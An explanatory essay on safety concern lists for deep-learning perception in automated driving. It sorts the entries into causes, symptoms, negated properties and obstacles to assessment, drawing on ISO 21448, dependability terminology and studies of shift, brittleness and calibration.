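# Causes, symptoms and desired properties in lists of deep-learning safety concerns

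## What a safety concern list is and how a perception error becomes an accident

A safety concern list is a published catalogue of issues, called safety concerns, that may make a system unsafe because one of its parts is a deep neural network. Such a network is a program that learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. Engineers write these lists mainly for automated driving, where cars use deep neural networks for perception, which means working out what is on the road from camera images and other sensor readings. The people who build the car have to show that they have dealt with each concern.

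### What a perception network does

A camera delivers an image as a grid of pixel values. A perception network takes this grid and outputs either a labeled box around each pedestrian and vehicle or a label for every pixel ("road", "person", "bus"). Other software then merges this with the output of other sensors, plans a path, and brakes or steers. The network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. The last layer's output is the prediction, usually a probability p(y | x) for each possible label y given the image x.

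To train the network, developers record a dataset of N images, and annotators, mostly working by hand, attach the right answer yᵢ to each image xᵢ. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters θ in small steps to bring down the loss:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The loss is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out that a network trained this way learns correlations between pixels and labels, not semantic or causal relationships. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, add that the usual classification loss does not account for which mistakes are dangerous, though labelling a person as road is worse than labelling a bus as a truck.

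Developers test a network by holding back part of the data, running the trained network on it and counting the errors. The score is a reliable estimate of performance on the road only if the training images, the test images and the images the network will later process on the road are all independent draws from the same distribution. This condition is easily broken. For example, Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, so a network would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. A difference between the data developers used and the data the network receives in use is called distributional shift.

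Nobody can write checkable rules that define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, across every coat, posture, pram and half-hidden view. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that correct outputs cannot be completely specified for any but the most trivial applications. Developers use a network for this reason. They choose the data, the loss and the layout of the layers, and the network's properties then emerge from training. Two networks can reach the same score but have quite different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

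Engineers can specify the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. They describe it in terms of weather, road types and traffic, but the network processes pixels, whose possible combinations are practically infinite. A team can therefore use the ODD to decide where and when to record data, but not to determine in detail what the data will contain.

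### Who writes the lists and what they are for

Willers and three other engineers at the car supplier Bosch published a list of nine concerns in 2020. Two of the four, with two other Bosch colleagues, revised it in 2024 into fourteen concerns under four headings: the open world, data, network characteristics, and analysis and evaluation.

The definition of a safety concern narrowed between 2020 and 2024. In 2020 it covered both direct causes of a weakness in the system and black-box traits that make safety hard to assess. In 2024 Abrecht and colleagues define it only as a source of such a weakness, but "incomprehensibility" stayed on the list, and their main objection to it is still that it limits the argument for safety.

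A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A concern list gives this argument its structure, because the team goes through the concerns one by one and sets mitigations against each. A mitigation, in the broad sense needed for these lists, is any measure listed against a concern, whether it removes a cause, catches an error or supplies evidence. The German research project "Safe AI for Automated Driving" used safety concerns both to structure its safety argument and to develop mitigation methods.

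A shared list also helps the system engineers, machine learning engineers, data engineers, testers and safety engineers who build a perception system agree on who handles what. Abrecht and colleagues argue for listing problems separately from solutions because a concern such as brittleness recurs across projects, whereas engineers can only judge a mitigation on a concrete system with a particular task.

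### From a weakness to a collision

Car makers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software bug. But a perception network can miss a pedestrian even when every chip and line of code works as intended. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, for such cases. Engineers shorten "safety of the intended functionality" to SOTIF. A second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, but the 2022 edition is still the published one.

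ISO 21448 centres on a cause-and-effect model, which Abrecht and colleagues illustrate with a car approaching a stop sign. The scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker has designed to make a network err. The attacker only has to change what the camera picks up, not break into the car's software.

The chain begins with a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness in a component's specification or performance that can cause a wrong output even when nothing is broken. A specification is insufficient if, for example, it leaves out an uncommon road sign. Performance is insufficient if a sensor's range is too short or, as here, if an irrelevant pattern can make the network's output wrong. The network has this weakness once training ends, but the weakness has no effect on a drive without a patch.

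The next element is a *triggering condition*, something in the scene or input that activates the insufficiency, which here is the patch. A triggering condition is often a combination of factors. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) counts the missed object as part of the condition, along with whatever made it harder to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

As a result, the network's output contains no stop sign, which is an *output insufficiency*. This error in one component may go no further, because a second sensor or a stored map may supply the missing sign. Similarly, a detector that misses an obstacle in a single camera frame may delay braking slightly, but harder braking afterwards makes up for it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that danger typically comes from a pattern of errors over time, and they criticise ISO's model for having no concept for such a pattern.

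If nothing makes up for the missing sign, the car drives on through the junction. This is *hazardous behaviour*, a term that applies to the whole vehicle, never to the network alone. *Harm* occurs only if there is someone to hit and nobody involved manages to avoid the collision, so at an empty junction the same behaviour is just a traffic offence. ISO treats these two conditions as contributing factors and keeps the word "source" for the hazard that the vehicle's behaviour creates.

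The patch is a slightly awkward example because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to another standard. Abrecht and colleagues give a second example that involves no attacker. A new kind of road sign requires drivers to stop, but the network fails to recognise it because the training data contained nothing like it. The steps are the same as in the patch example. If the network happens to mistake the new sign for another sign that also means stop, the car stops and the error does no damage.

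Under this model, it makes sense to list concerns even though a list of wrong outputs would be shorter, because the same wrong output can have different causes. A network can miss a stop sign because of a patch, because of glare or because the sign is new, and a remedy for one cause may not help with the others.

ISO has since extended the approach to AI components generally in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, which builds on both earlier standards and proposes a causal model of where functional insufficiencies in AI systems come from. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), this document shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. The vocabulary is not settled, as ISO moved the document into revision in February 2026 and the first volume of a planned successor series, *Road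 Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, covers definitions and concepts.

### The older chain: fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain of this kind for computing systems. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's total state, internal and external, that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until an input, called the activation pattern, makes it active.

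The two vocabularies fit together fairly well, and ISO grants that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. For the stop sign the correspondence looks roughly like this:

| ISO 21448 | The stop-sign case | Avižienis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | An irrelevant pattern can change the network's output | Dormant internal fault; also a vulnerability, since it lets an outside fault do damage |
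| Triggering condition | The patch | Activation pattern; here also a malicious external fault, or attack |
| No separate term | Wrong values in the network's inner layers | Error |
| Output insufficiency | No stop sign in the output | Failure of the network, and so a fault in the vehicle |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car drives through | Failure of the vehicle |

ISO's wording in the fourth row implies that a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. A missed sign can therefore be a cause or an effect, depending on where the analyst draws the system boundary. The network's developers treat it as an effect to be explained, while the engineer who writes the braking software treats it as a cause.

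Avižienis and colleagues also sort their subject under three separate headings. *Attributes* are what people want from a system, such as reliability or safety. *Threats* are what goes wrong (faults, errors and failures). *Means* are the four things engineers do about it: prevent faults, tolerate them, remove them, and forecast how many remain and what they will lead to. Robustness, which they define as dependability with respect to external faults, is an attribute. In their scheme, "lack of robustness" would be an odd entry in a list of faults, because it means that something desirable is missing but doesn't identify what went wrong.

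### Four kinds of entry

A leaking house is enough to separate the kinds of thing that turn up in concern lists.

A *cause* creates a functional insufficiency or leaves one in place. In the house, it is the cracked roof tile. In a perception system, it may be training data in which a certain type of road user rarely appears.

A *symptom* is an observable weakness or error with underlying causes. A brown stain on a bedroom ceiling can be a symptom of a broken roof tile, and painting over the stain doesn't fix the tile. In a neural network, one symptom is brittleness, which means that the output changes greatly when the input changes in ways that don't alter the meaning of the scene.

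A *desired property* is a quality a system should have. Many lists contain entries that only record the lack of such a property, such as "lack of robustness". Like a surveyor's note that a roof is not watertight, these entries describe a shortfall without giving its cause.

An *obstacle to assessment* makes safety harder to judge without itself making the network err. If the loft has no hatch, the missing hatch doesn't let rain in, but nobody can go up to check the tiles. Similarly, if developers cannot interpret a network's inner workings, they would struggle to show that it is always right, even if it is. Avižienis and colleagues have no category for this among their threats, but they define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", and an obstacle to assessment makes that trust harder to justify.

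These labels depend on the question someone is asking. If frost cracked the tile, the crack is a symptom to anyone investigating the frost. Fixing the functional insufficiency as the reference point removes most of the ambiguity, but some remains in the two road-sign examples. For the new sign, the safety concern is that nobody had trained the network on similar signs, which is a fact about how people built it. For the patch, Abrecht and colleagues name brittleness as the source of the functional insufficiency, but it is hard to say what the insufficiency would be other than the brittleness itself. The term "safety concern" therefore covers both a cause and something that looks much more like a symptom.

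Engineers use safety concern lists to trace hazards to their origins, to choose mitigations, and to claim in a safety case that they have covered every concern. How are these uses affected when one list mixes causes, symptoms, missing properties and obstacles to assessment?

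## Where the entries of the published lists fall

The first of the nine concerns listed by Willers and colleagues is that the development data may approximate the real world poorly. For instance, the dataset may contain too few of some road users, or the camera may sit at a slightly different angle in another model of car. The second is distributional shift over time, because the world keeps changing after training ends and manufacturers release vehicles with new shapes. Two entries are about what people can find out. The network's behaviour is incomprehensible, and its behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown because meeting enough of them by chance would take an impractical amount of driving. Another two, unreliable confidence information and brittleness, are weaknesses of the trained network. The other three concern testing and labelling: test images may resemble training images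 too closely, labels may be poor, and the usual metrics don't account for safety.

By 2024, discussions among safety experts had expanded the list from nine concerns to fourteen. Abrecht and colleagues kept six entries, split the one about the data distribution into four, broadened the two about confidence and metrics, and added two more. The first addition, "Idiosyncrasies of the model building process", covers side effects of the developers' choices of loss, architecture and training data. The second, "Misalignment of intention, specification, and implementation", covers the gaps between what people wanted, what they wrote down and what the trained network does.

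The four headings group concerns by where in a project they originate, not by their role in the chain from weakness to accident. The data heading, for example, covers both poor labels, which cause the network to learn something false, and leakage between training and test data, which inflates the test score.

### What each definition lets in

The 2020 definition covers black-box traits as well as the root causes of a functional insufficiency. Willers and colleagues trace the root causes to how a network learns. It has to estimate the joint distribution p(x, y) of images and labels from a finite dataset, and it errs wherever the estimate is poor. The black-box traits arise because a network projects its input into high-dimensional spaces that mean very little to people. Oddly, the diagram that accompanies this definition includes only root causes. It shows concerns leading to insufficiencies,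 and a triggering event then bringing out an error.

The 2024 definition counts only sources of an insufficiency as concerns, which matches the diagram. Abrecht and colleagues add that concerns make wrong outputs more likely.

This suggests that we can check an entry against a trained network with parameters θ by correcting the problem it describes at the point in the project where it arose, and keeping everything else the same. If training now ends with different parameters and some images get a different output, the entry was a source. If θ is the same and only a test score or an engineer's opinion has changed, the entry was an obstacle to assessment.

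Leakage fails this check. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and 400 of them are near-copies of training images because they come from the same video sequences. The network gets 2% of the near-copies wrong and 10% of the other images. The measured error rate is 6.8%, while the rate on fresh images is 10%. Replacing the 400 images with fresh ones corrects the measured rate, but the network still makes the same mistakes as before. Abrecht and colleagues likewise say that leakage makes the evaluation biased and unreliable. They also cite evidence that repeated use of one test set need not lead developers to pick the wrong network.

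Safety-agnostic metrics, another listed concern, can distort a network's safety rating but don't change what the network does on the road. In an example from Willers and colleagues, a car is driving at 30 km/h, and a standard metric treats a missed pedestrian 500 metres away the same as one directly in front of the bumper. The network then gets a worse safety rating than it deserves. Abrecht and colleagues point out the opposite error, in which many easy images hide failures on the hard ones.

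Leakage can leave a weakness in place because people act on scores. If an inflated score ends development a month early, a weakness that further training would have removed goes into the car. A defender of the 2024 definition could argue on this basis that leakage is a source of the weakness, and the line between causes and obstacles does depend on holding the developers' decisions fixed. But if everything that leaves a weakness in place counts as its source, then so do a tight budget and a launch date, and the definition excludes very little.

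With later decisions held fixed, the entries sort roughly as follows.

| Abrecht and colleagues | Willers and colleagues | Kind | Doubtful because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | Data distribution a poor approximation of the real world | Cause | Also an obstacle: nobody can test against a specification that nobody can write |
| Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Data distribution (as above) | Cause | |
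| Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Cause | It happens after training, so it may only supply triggering conditions |
| Leakage in the development cycle | Inadequate separation of test and training data | Obstacle to assessment | |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Dependence on labelling quality | Cause | An obstacle where the bad labels are in the test set |
| Susceptibility to data biases | Data distribution (as above) | Cause | The bias is in the data, the susceptibility in the network |
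| Domain mismatch | Data distribution (as above) | Cause | An obstacle where only the test data are from the wrong domain |
| Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | New in 2024 | Cause | |
| Uncertainty quantification challenges | Unreliable confidence information | Negated desired property | Engineers can measure it, so also a symptom; the 2024 name suggests an obstacle |
| Brittleness | Brittleness of DNNs | Symptom | Negates robustness, and may be the insufficiency itself |
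| Incomprehensibility | Incomprehensible behaviour | Obstacle to assessment | |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | New in 2024 | Cause | Fits almost any functional insufficiency |
| Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Obstacle to assessment | |
| Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Obstacle to assessment | The missing data also make errors likelier |

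Eight of the fourteen entries are causes, though six of those classifications are open to doubt. Four are obstacles to assessment. The 2020 definition includes such obstacles, but the 2024 definition, read strictly, does not. The grammatical form of an entry's name is a poor guide to its category. "Incomprehensibility" and "brittleness" both negate something desirable, but a brittle network gives wrong outputs, while an incomprehensible one may give no wrong outputs.

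Two of the doubts arise because labels and images are used for both training and testing, so a single entry can cover two different faults. If annotators mislabel cyclists as pedestrians in the training set, the network learns the mistake. If they do so only in the test set, the network may classify cyclists correctly and have those answers scored as errors. An engineer could resolve these cases by splitting the entry. Abrecht and colleagues have in effect done this for rare situations, listing sparse data once as insufficient coverage and once as unknown predictions.

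Other teams' lists are mixed in much the same way. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021) presents the version that the German project of the same name used, in which concerns about network characteristics, data and metrics all contribute to functional insufficiencies. *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods* (Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu, 2022) aims to identify the underlying causes of faults. Its nine entries include incomplete datasets and ill-matched architectures, which are causes, but also incompatible benchmarks and black-box behaviour. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) defines a concern as any underlying issue specific to AI that may harm safety, which is broad enough to allow this mixture openly. Its examples include lack of robustness (a missing property), lack of explainability (an obstacle) and poor model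 design choice (a cause).

### Distributional shift

Let p_dev(x, y) be the distribution of images and labels during development, and p_use(x, y) the distribution on the road. There is a shift if the two differ. Neither distribution mentions a network. The network comes in only when someone asks what the shift costs. If ℓ(θ; x, y) is the loss on one labelled image, the change in the expected loss is

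R_use(θ) − R_dev(θ) = ∫ [p_use(x, y) − p_dev(x, y)] ℓ(θ; x, y) dx dy

If a network does equally well on every image, ℓ is constant and comes out of the integral. What remains is zero because both distributions integrate to one, so no shift raises the network's expected loss. More generally, if the loss always lies between 0 and B, the expected loss can rise by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The shift therefore limits how much the expected loss can rise, but the actual rise also depends on the network.

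Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, came close to varying only the shift. They replayed the same simulated traffic scenes through fourteen camera rigs that differed in the number, positions, angles and fields of view of their cameras. They trained four 3D object detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. When the field of view differed from training, the performance of three detectors nearly collapsed. The fourth, Fast-BEV, avoided this, but its performance fell sharply on the rigs for a fire engine and a heavy lorry.

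They also calculated a distance between rigs from the camera specifications, fitting the formula's weights to each detector's observed losses. On rigs left out of the fitting, this distance ranked the difficult transfers well for three detectors (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80) but hardly at all for Fast-BEV (0.10). When they fitted one set of weights to all four detectors, Fast-BEV's correlation rose to 0.59 and the others stayed around 0.7. The size of the shift thus predicts a fair part of the ranking whichever network is used, and the rest depends on the network. The detectors were small and had low accuracy even on their own rigs, and the whole study took place in simulation, so the correlations are better evidence for the general pattern than for any production system.

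Real images show the same dependence. *WHU-Infra3D* (2026), a benchmark for mapping roadside infrastructure, trains detectors on two cities and tests them on a third. Conventional detectors, which can detect only a fixed list of classes, performed much worse in the unseen city. Fine-tuned open-vocabulary detectors, which detect the objects named in a text prompt, avoided most of this drop.

Shift is harder to place in the ISO chain. Suppose developers finish training a network in 2026 and a manufacturer brings out an oddly shaped delivery vehicle in 2028. The parameters θ are the same in both years, so whatever makes the network miss the new vehicle was already there in 2026. On a strict reading, then, the shift created no weakness and only supplied a triggering condition for an old one. But a functional insufficiency is a shortfall against what the car needs to perceive, and in 2026 no car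 needed to perceive a vehicle that didn't exist. On this reading, the shift is a cause because it turned a harmless gap into an insufficiency.

Both readings seem defensible. The choice depends on whether a team judges the network against the world as it is at release or as it changes over the car's life. ISO 21448 requires monitoring in the field, which favours the longer view.

Domain mismatch is easier to classify, although it is mathematically the same relation. If the training images come from a different camera than the car's, the difference exists before training ends. Training on the right images would have produced different parameters, so the mismatch is a cause. Abrecht and colleagues attribute one entry to changes in the world and the other to how people capture and process data, which happens to match this difference in timing fairly well.

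### Brittleness

A network f is brittle at an image x if some change t preserves the meaning of the scene but makes f(t(x)) very different from f(x). Brittleness is a disposition, so a network has it even when it isn't running, just as a glass is fragile while it sits on a shelf. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network detects a person after someone pastes a guitar over part of a picture of a monkey. They also count instability over time as brittleness, such as when a detector finds a pedestrian in one video frame and misses them in the next.

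The disposition belongs to the network, so two networks can differ in it under the same disturbance. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) pixelated a standard set of photographs by shrinking each image and enlarging it again, then tested a range of open-vocabulary detectors on the results. GLEE-Pro kept 84% of the accuracy it had on the originals, while YOLO-World-XL kept only 27%.

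Strong pixelation destroys information as well as changing the image's appearance. At the harshest setting, each side of the image shrinks by a factor of 32, so an object 32 pixels tall becomes one pixel tall, and a network that misses it shouldn't be called brittle. This loss of information makes the absolute figures hard to interpret, but it does not explain the gap between the detectors, since they all received the same images.

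Pathak and colleagues then looked for what caused the gap. Detectors with similar vision backbones (the part of the network that turns pixels into features) had similar robustness, even when the rest of the architecture differed. The amount of pretraining data mattered little. Within the GLEE family, the smallest version, which has an older type of backbone, kept only 50% of its accuracy, while GLEE-Pro, trained with the same procedure, kept 84%. If the backbone makes a detector brittle, then brittleness is a symptom, and the developers' choice of architecture is a cause.

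However, the explanation of an accident on the road starts with brittleness. The patch on the stop sign worked because the network was brittle. Abrecht and colleagues call brittleness a source in this sense, and it can be a symptom as well, just as a fever can be both a symptom of an infection and the cause of a fall.

The entry "brittleness" is also a negated property. Hüger shows that the German project turned "brittleness" on the list of concerns into the requirement "robustness", meaning performance even under reasonable perturbations, and measures it as performance on corrupted images. The change preserves the meaning because the two words describe opposite ends of one scale.

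The border with distributional shift is also uncertain. Both Bosch lists mention weather under brittleness, and the 2024 list also mentions it under shift over time (summer and winter) and under domain mismatch. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, provide a test case. They trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. At night, mean average precision (a standard measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell by between 50% and 63%, depending on the detector, while fog made almost no difference.

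This result can be filed under shift, because the training set contained no night scenes, or equally under brittleness, because darkness does not change whether an object is a bus. Shift is a difference between the road and the training data, while brittleness is a difference between the network's outputs on two versions of the same scene. The night images also come from another dataset, so darkness may not account for the whole drop.

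### Unreliable confidence

Along with each detection, a network reports how confident it is. The confidence is well calibrated if, among all detections with confidence c, the fraction that are correct is also c. Engineers commonly measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N detections into bins B₁, …, B_M by confidence, and in each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct detections:

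ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Perfect calibration gives zero. Willers and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the number of bins.

A network can be inaccurate and well calibrated, or the reverse. At night, YOLO11m, one of the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, lost 54% of its accuracy, but its calibration error fell slightly, from 0.021 on clear days to 0.014. Another detector, DETR, lost 63% of its accuracy, and its calibration error rose from 0.44 to 0.58. DETR was weak even on clear days, so it may just have needed more training, but the YOLO11m result alone shows that inaccuracy and poor calibration are separate faults.

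A low calibration error does not guarantee that a network detects objects reliably, because the error is calculated only over the detections the network makes. A pedestrian it misses has no confidence value and so adds nothing to the error. YOLO11m's accuracy on buses, for example, fell by 78% at night while its calibration error stayed low.

A wrong confidence value does harm only through something that uses it. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a decision rule from Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. Suppose that a box has probability p of being a real object, and that missing an object is λ times as bad as raising a false alarm. Keeping the box has an expected cost of 1 − p, and dropping it has an expected cost of λp. The car should keep the box if 1 − p ≤ λp, which is the same as

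p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the car's rule is to keep every box with p of at least 0.1. If the detector reports 0.05 for a kind of box that is real 20% of the time, the rule discards objects it should keep, whereas the same wrong number would be harmless without the rule.

Taylor and colleagues also tested a fixed rule under changing conditions. They chose a confidence threshold on clear days so that a detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. With the same threshold at night, the detector missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for the night conditions brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The detector's parameters were the same throughout. The fault may lie in the fixed threshold rather than in the detector's confidence values, since lower confidence in the dark can be appropriate.

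Calling confidence a second output is a simplification for detectors. When a network labels every pixel, the label is the class with the highest score, so rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the label the same. A detector produces many candidate boxes, and other software receives only those whose confidence passes a threshold, so a pedestrian given too low a confidence is missed. For a detector, the entry is therefore closer to an ordinary wrong output than its name suggests.

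Unreliable confidence is closely related to distributional shift but distinct from it. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) report in *Query2Uncertainty* that modern three-dimensional detectors remain poorly calibrated, especially under shift, and that corrections tuned on familiar data fail on shifted data. Shift is therefore a cause of unreliable confidence. *Query2Uncertainty* adds that bad confidence values may make the tracking and planning software brittle, so one concern on the list can help cause another, or something very like it, elsewhere in the car. But *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, treats miscalibration as a property of the model's output distribution, distinct from the gap between domains. Calibration can get worse even when engineers have made the network's internal features match across domains.

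"Unreliable confidence information" in the earlier Bosch list became "Uncertainty quantification challenges" in the later one, which complicates the entry's classification. The first name refers to the lack of a desirable quality, while the second describes a difficulty for engineers. Abrecht and colleagues use the wider title to include kinds of uncertainty that may be impossible to quantify at the level of the network or even of the whole system, and that part of the entry looks like an obstacle to assessment.

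### Lack of interpretability

Publishing a complete and readable account of how a detector arrives at its outputs changes neither its parameters nor its output for any image, so a network that everyone understands can still be dangerous. Interpretability differs in this way from the other three entries, each of which can contribute to a wrong output or a wrong decision on a particular drive.

With a neural network, people lose a way to find and rule out errors. Willers and colleagues note that engineers can hardly derive a causal relation between pixels and predictions, so weaknesses and their causes are difficult or impossible to identify. In a conventional program, an engineer can find the line of code that led to a missed sign, whereas Abrecht and colleagues write that evaluating a network consists mostly of statistical tests of a black box.

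Pathak and colleagues explained the failures of open-vocabulary detectors and reduced them in separate steps. They describe these detectors as among the most obscure deep learning models, because so many components interact. To explain the failures, they compared the features that clean and pixelated images produced in successive layers, and found that noise disturbed the early layers most. Layers at similar depths were affected in similar ways, which helps to explain why detectors with similar backbones fail alike. This analysis did not change the detectors' errors. To reduce them, Pathak and colleagues had to train a small addition to the network, which used 96 times fewer trainable parameters than retraining the whole detector and improved robustness on real driving images.

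The researchers learned from their explanation where to intervene, so a lack of interpretability can prolong a weakness. But as with leakage, it does so through what the developers fail to do next. Interpretability also depends on who examines the model and with what tools. The study made the detector easier to understand but no less brittle.

### One observation under two entries

Some doubts remain even when the definitions are clear and an engineer has all the data. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a rainy night drive in which the perception system's confidence rises and then drops. The networks in an ensemble also disagree strongly about the scene. Detection is therefore delayed and unstable, which leaves the car less time to react.

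Abrecht and colleagues' account of brittleness explicitly includes confidence that varies sharply over a short video sequence, so it covers this case. But because it is the confidence that varies, an engineer could also log the case under uncertainty quantification. Another might log it as a domain mismatch because of the rain and darkness. The strong disagreement within the ensemble could even count as a working alarm, since it gave the system as a whole evidence that its perception was unreliable.

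Neither of the Bosch papers reports a test of whether people working independently sort the entries the same way, so the kinds in the table rest on argument alone. A simple test would be to give a group of engineers the entries without their headings, along with definitions of the four kinds, and measure how far their agreement exceeds chance. They would probably agree well on leakage and poorly on brittleness. Abrecht and colleagues accept that their concerns partly overlap and don't consider this a problem, because a mitigation that works where concerns overlap addresses all of those concerns.

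## The case for one mixed list

A list that mixes causes, symptoms and obstacles to assessment can still follow a principle. Abrecht and colleagues argue that a list should contain problems and leave out solutions, so that engineers agree on what can go wrong before they argue about how to respond. They therefore criticize a list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety by Hendrycks and colleagues, which mixes the two under the headings robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Robustness is something that networks lack, whereas monitoring is a measure that engineers can take against several weaknesses. A team using this list could install a monitor and tick off an entry without deciding which weakness the monitor is for.

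### Why problems come first

Problems and mitigations don't match one to one. Engineers can defend against an adversarial patch by training the network on patched images or by combining the camera's output with that of another sensor (sensor fusion). Sensor fusion also helps when a detector finds an object in one frame and loses it in the next, and it supports estimates of the system's uncertainty. A team that organised its safety work by mitigation would list "sensor fusion" once and might never ask how much it helped with each of these problems.

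Concerns such as brittleness recur across projects, so a supplier can reuse its written analysis of them for the next car. But it has to evaluate sensor fusion again for each car, because the benefit of a second sensor depends on details such as whether fog blinds both sensors at once.

A list of wrong outputs would not serve the same purpose, because one wrong output can have several causes with different remedies. Abrecht and colleagues also doubt that engineers can address wrong outputs directly.

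The four headings of the Bosch list help a company divide the work. Two of them, on the open world and on evaluation, describe difficulties that apply to any component of an automated car, with or without a neural network. The other two, on data and network characteristics, are specific to deep learning. A safety engineer with no background in machine learning can recognise about half of the list and see from the rest which colleagues to ask. If the team also records who is responsible for each concern, it can see where one engineer's work has to connect with another's.

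Abrecht and colleagues included "Misalignment of intention, specification, and implementation" mainly to stress that systems, safety and machine learning engineers have to work together. They concede that intentions and requirements arguably belong to systems and safety engineering, outside the network.

The best argument for a mixed list is probably that an entry is worth including, wherever it falls in the causal chain, if someone would otherwise neglect a necessary task. A list restricted to causes would omit leakage between training and test data, because leakage doesn't change the network, and the test engineer would lose a reminder to check for it. A kitchen safety checklist would likewise include both "gas left on" and "smoke alarm has no battery", though only the first can start a fire.

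### Overlap and the two kinds of shift

A list compiled in this way will contain overlapping entries, which Abrecht and colleagues consider harmless because one mitigation can address them all. Their example is drift detection, which checks whether the data reaching the network still resemble the data its developers used. Some drift detection methods address both distributional shift over time and domain mismatch, so a team can build one detector and cite it under both entries.

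They nevertheless keep two entries for shift, because developers control the cause of only one. Developers choose the cameras, the image processing and the recording locations, so they can reduce a domain mismatch before release. They can even use a mismatch on purpose, since training images from several types of camera provide natural data augmentation (added variety that helps a network generalise), and images from an unfamiliar camera can test robustness. Changes in the world come from outside the technical system. Developers can't stop other companies from selling new kinds of vehicle, for example, so they can only watch for such changes and update the network. Abrecht and colleagues prefer an extra entry to a broader joint one because safety engineers and the developers of mitigations might otherwise overlook this difference.

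The rule seems to be that two problems deserve separate entries if they call for different action. This is sensible for a working document, but it means that the number of entries reflects how people are expected to divide the work, which matters to anyone counting them.

### Twenty-four "AI hazards"

Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, offer another mixed list, developed mainly at the engineering company Siemens. Its 24 entries cover AI systems in general, though most concern deep neural networks. Schnitzer and colleagues call the entries "AI hazards", though car safety engineers use "hazard" in a different sense, and describe them as the root causes of AI risks. The team modelled the list partly on the European machinery directive, which has an annex of hazards common to machines. Developers who start from such a list don't have to think of every danger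 themselves.

Their opening example concerns pedestrian detection. They cite evidence that standard detectors find pedestrians with lighter skin more reliably than pedestrians with darker skin. The origin could be biased training data, and the bias could enter when people collect the data or when they prepare them. It could also be a poor choice of loss function or of performance metric. To find out, a team has to look in several places and involve several people, so Schnitzer and colleagues give every entry three tags:

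- *Life-cycle stage* records when to deal with the entry. The stages are scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. An entry can belong to several.
- *Mode* records how to deal with it. Engineers can measure a technical hazard such as overfitting (fitting the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers), sometimes automatically. A socio-technical hazard such as discrimination also needs human judgement about social values. A procedural hazard comes from how people work, and the remedy may be a written justification that a colleague reviews.
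- *Level* records where to act. Developers handle hazards of the AI system, meaning the software. Hazards of the whole application, which includes the hardware and its surroundings, need a wider group with experts from the field of use.

Eleven of the hazards are technical, ten are procedural and three are socio-technical. Nineteen belong to the AI system and five to the application. A selection shows how the tags work:

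| Entry | Life-cycle stage | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | All except modelling | Procedural | Application |
| Incorrect data labels | Data collection and preparation | Technical | System |
| Poor model design choices | Scoping; modelling | Procedural | System |
| Over- and underfitting | Modelling | Technical | System |
| Unreliability in corner cases | Modelling | Technical | System |
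| Lack of robustness | Modelling | Technical | System |
| Uncertainty concerns | Modelling | Technical | System |
| Lack of explainability | Modelling | Socio-technical | System |
| Data drift | Monitoring and maintenance | Technical | System |

Overfitting, uncertainty concerns, lack of robustness and unreliability in corner cases (rare or ambiguous inputs) have identical tags. But Schnitzer and colleagues write that overfitting can make a system behave unreliably on operational data, so one of these entries can cause another. They also write that a large response to a small input change "indicates unreliable outputs", which makes it a symptom. Lack of explainability is on the list because it can keep developers from noticing shortcomings in the data or the model, so it is largely an obstacle to assessment. The list's stated subject is root causes, but it is as mixed as the Bosch lists,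 and no tag shows which entries lead to which.

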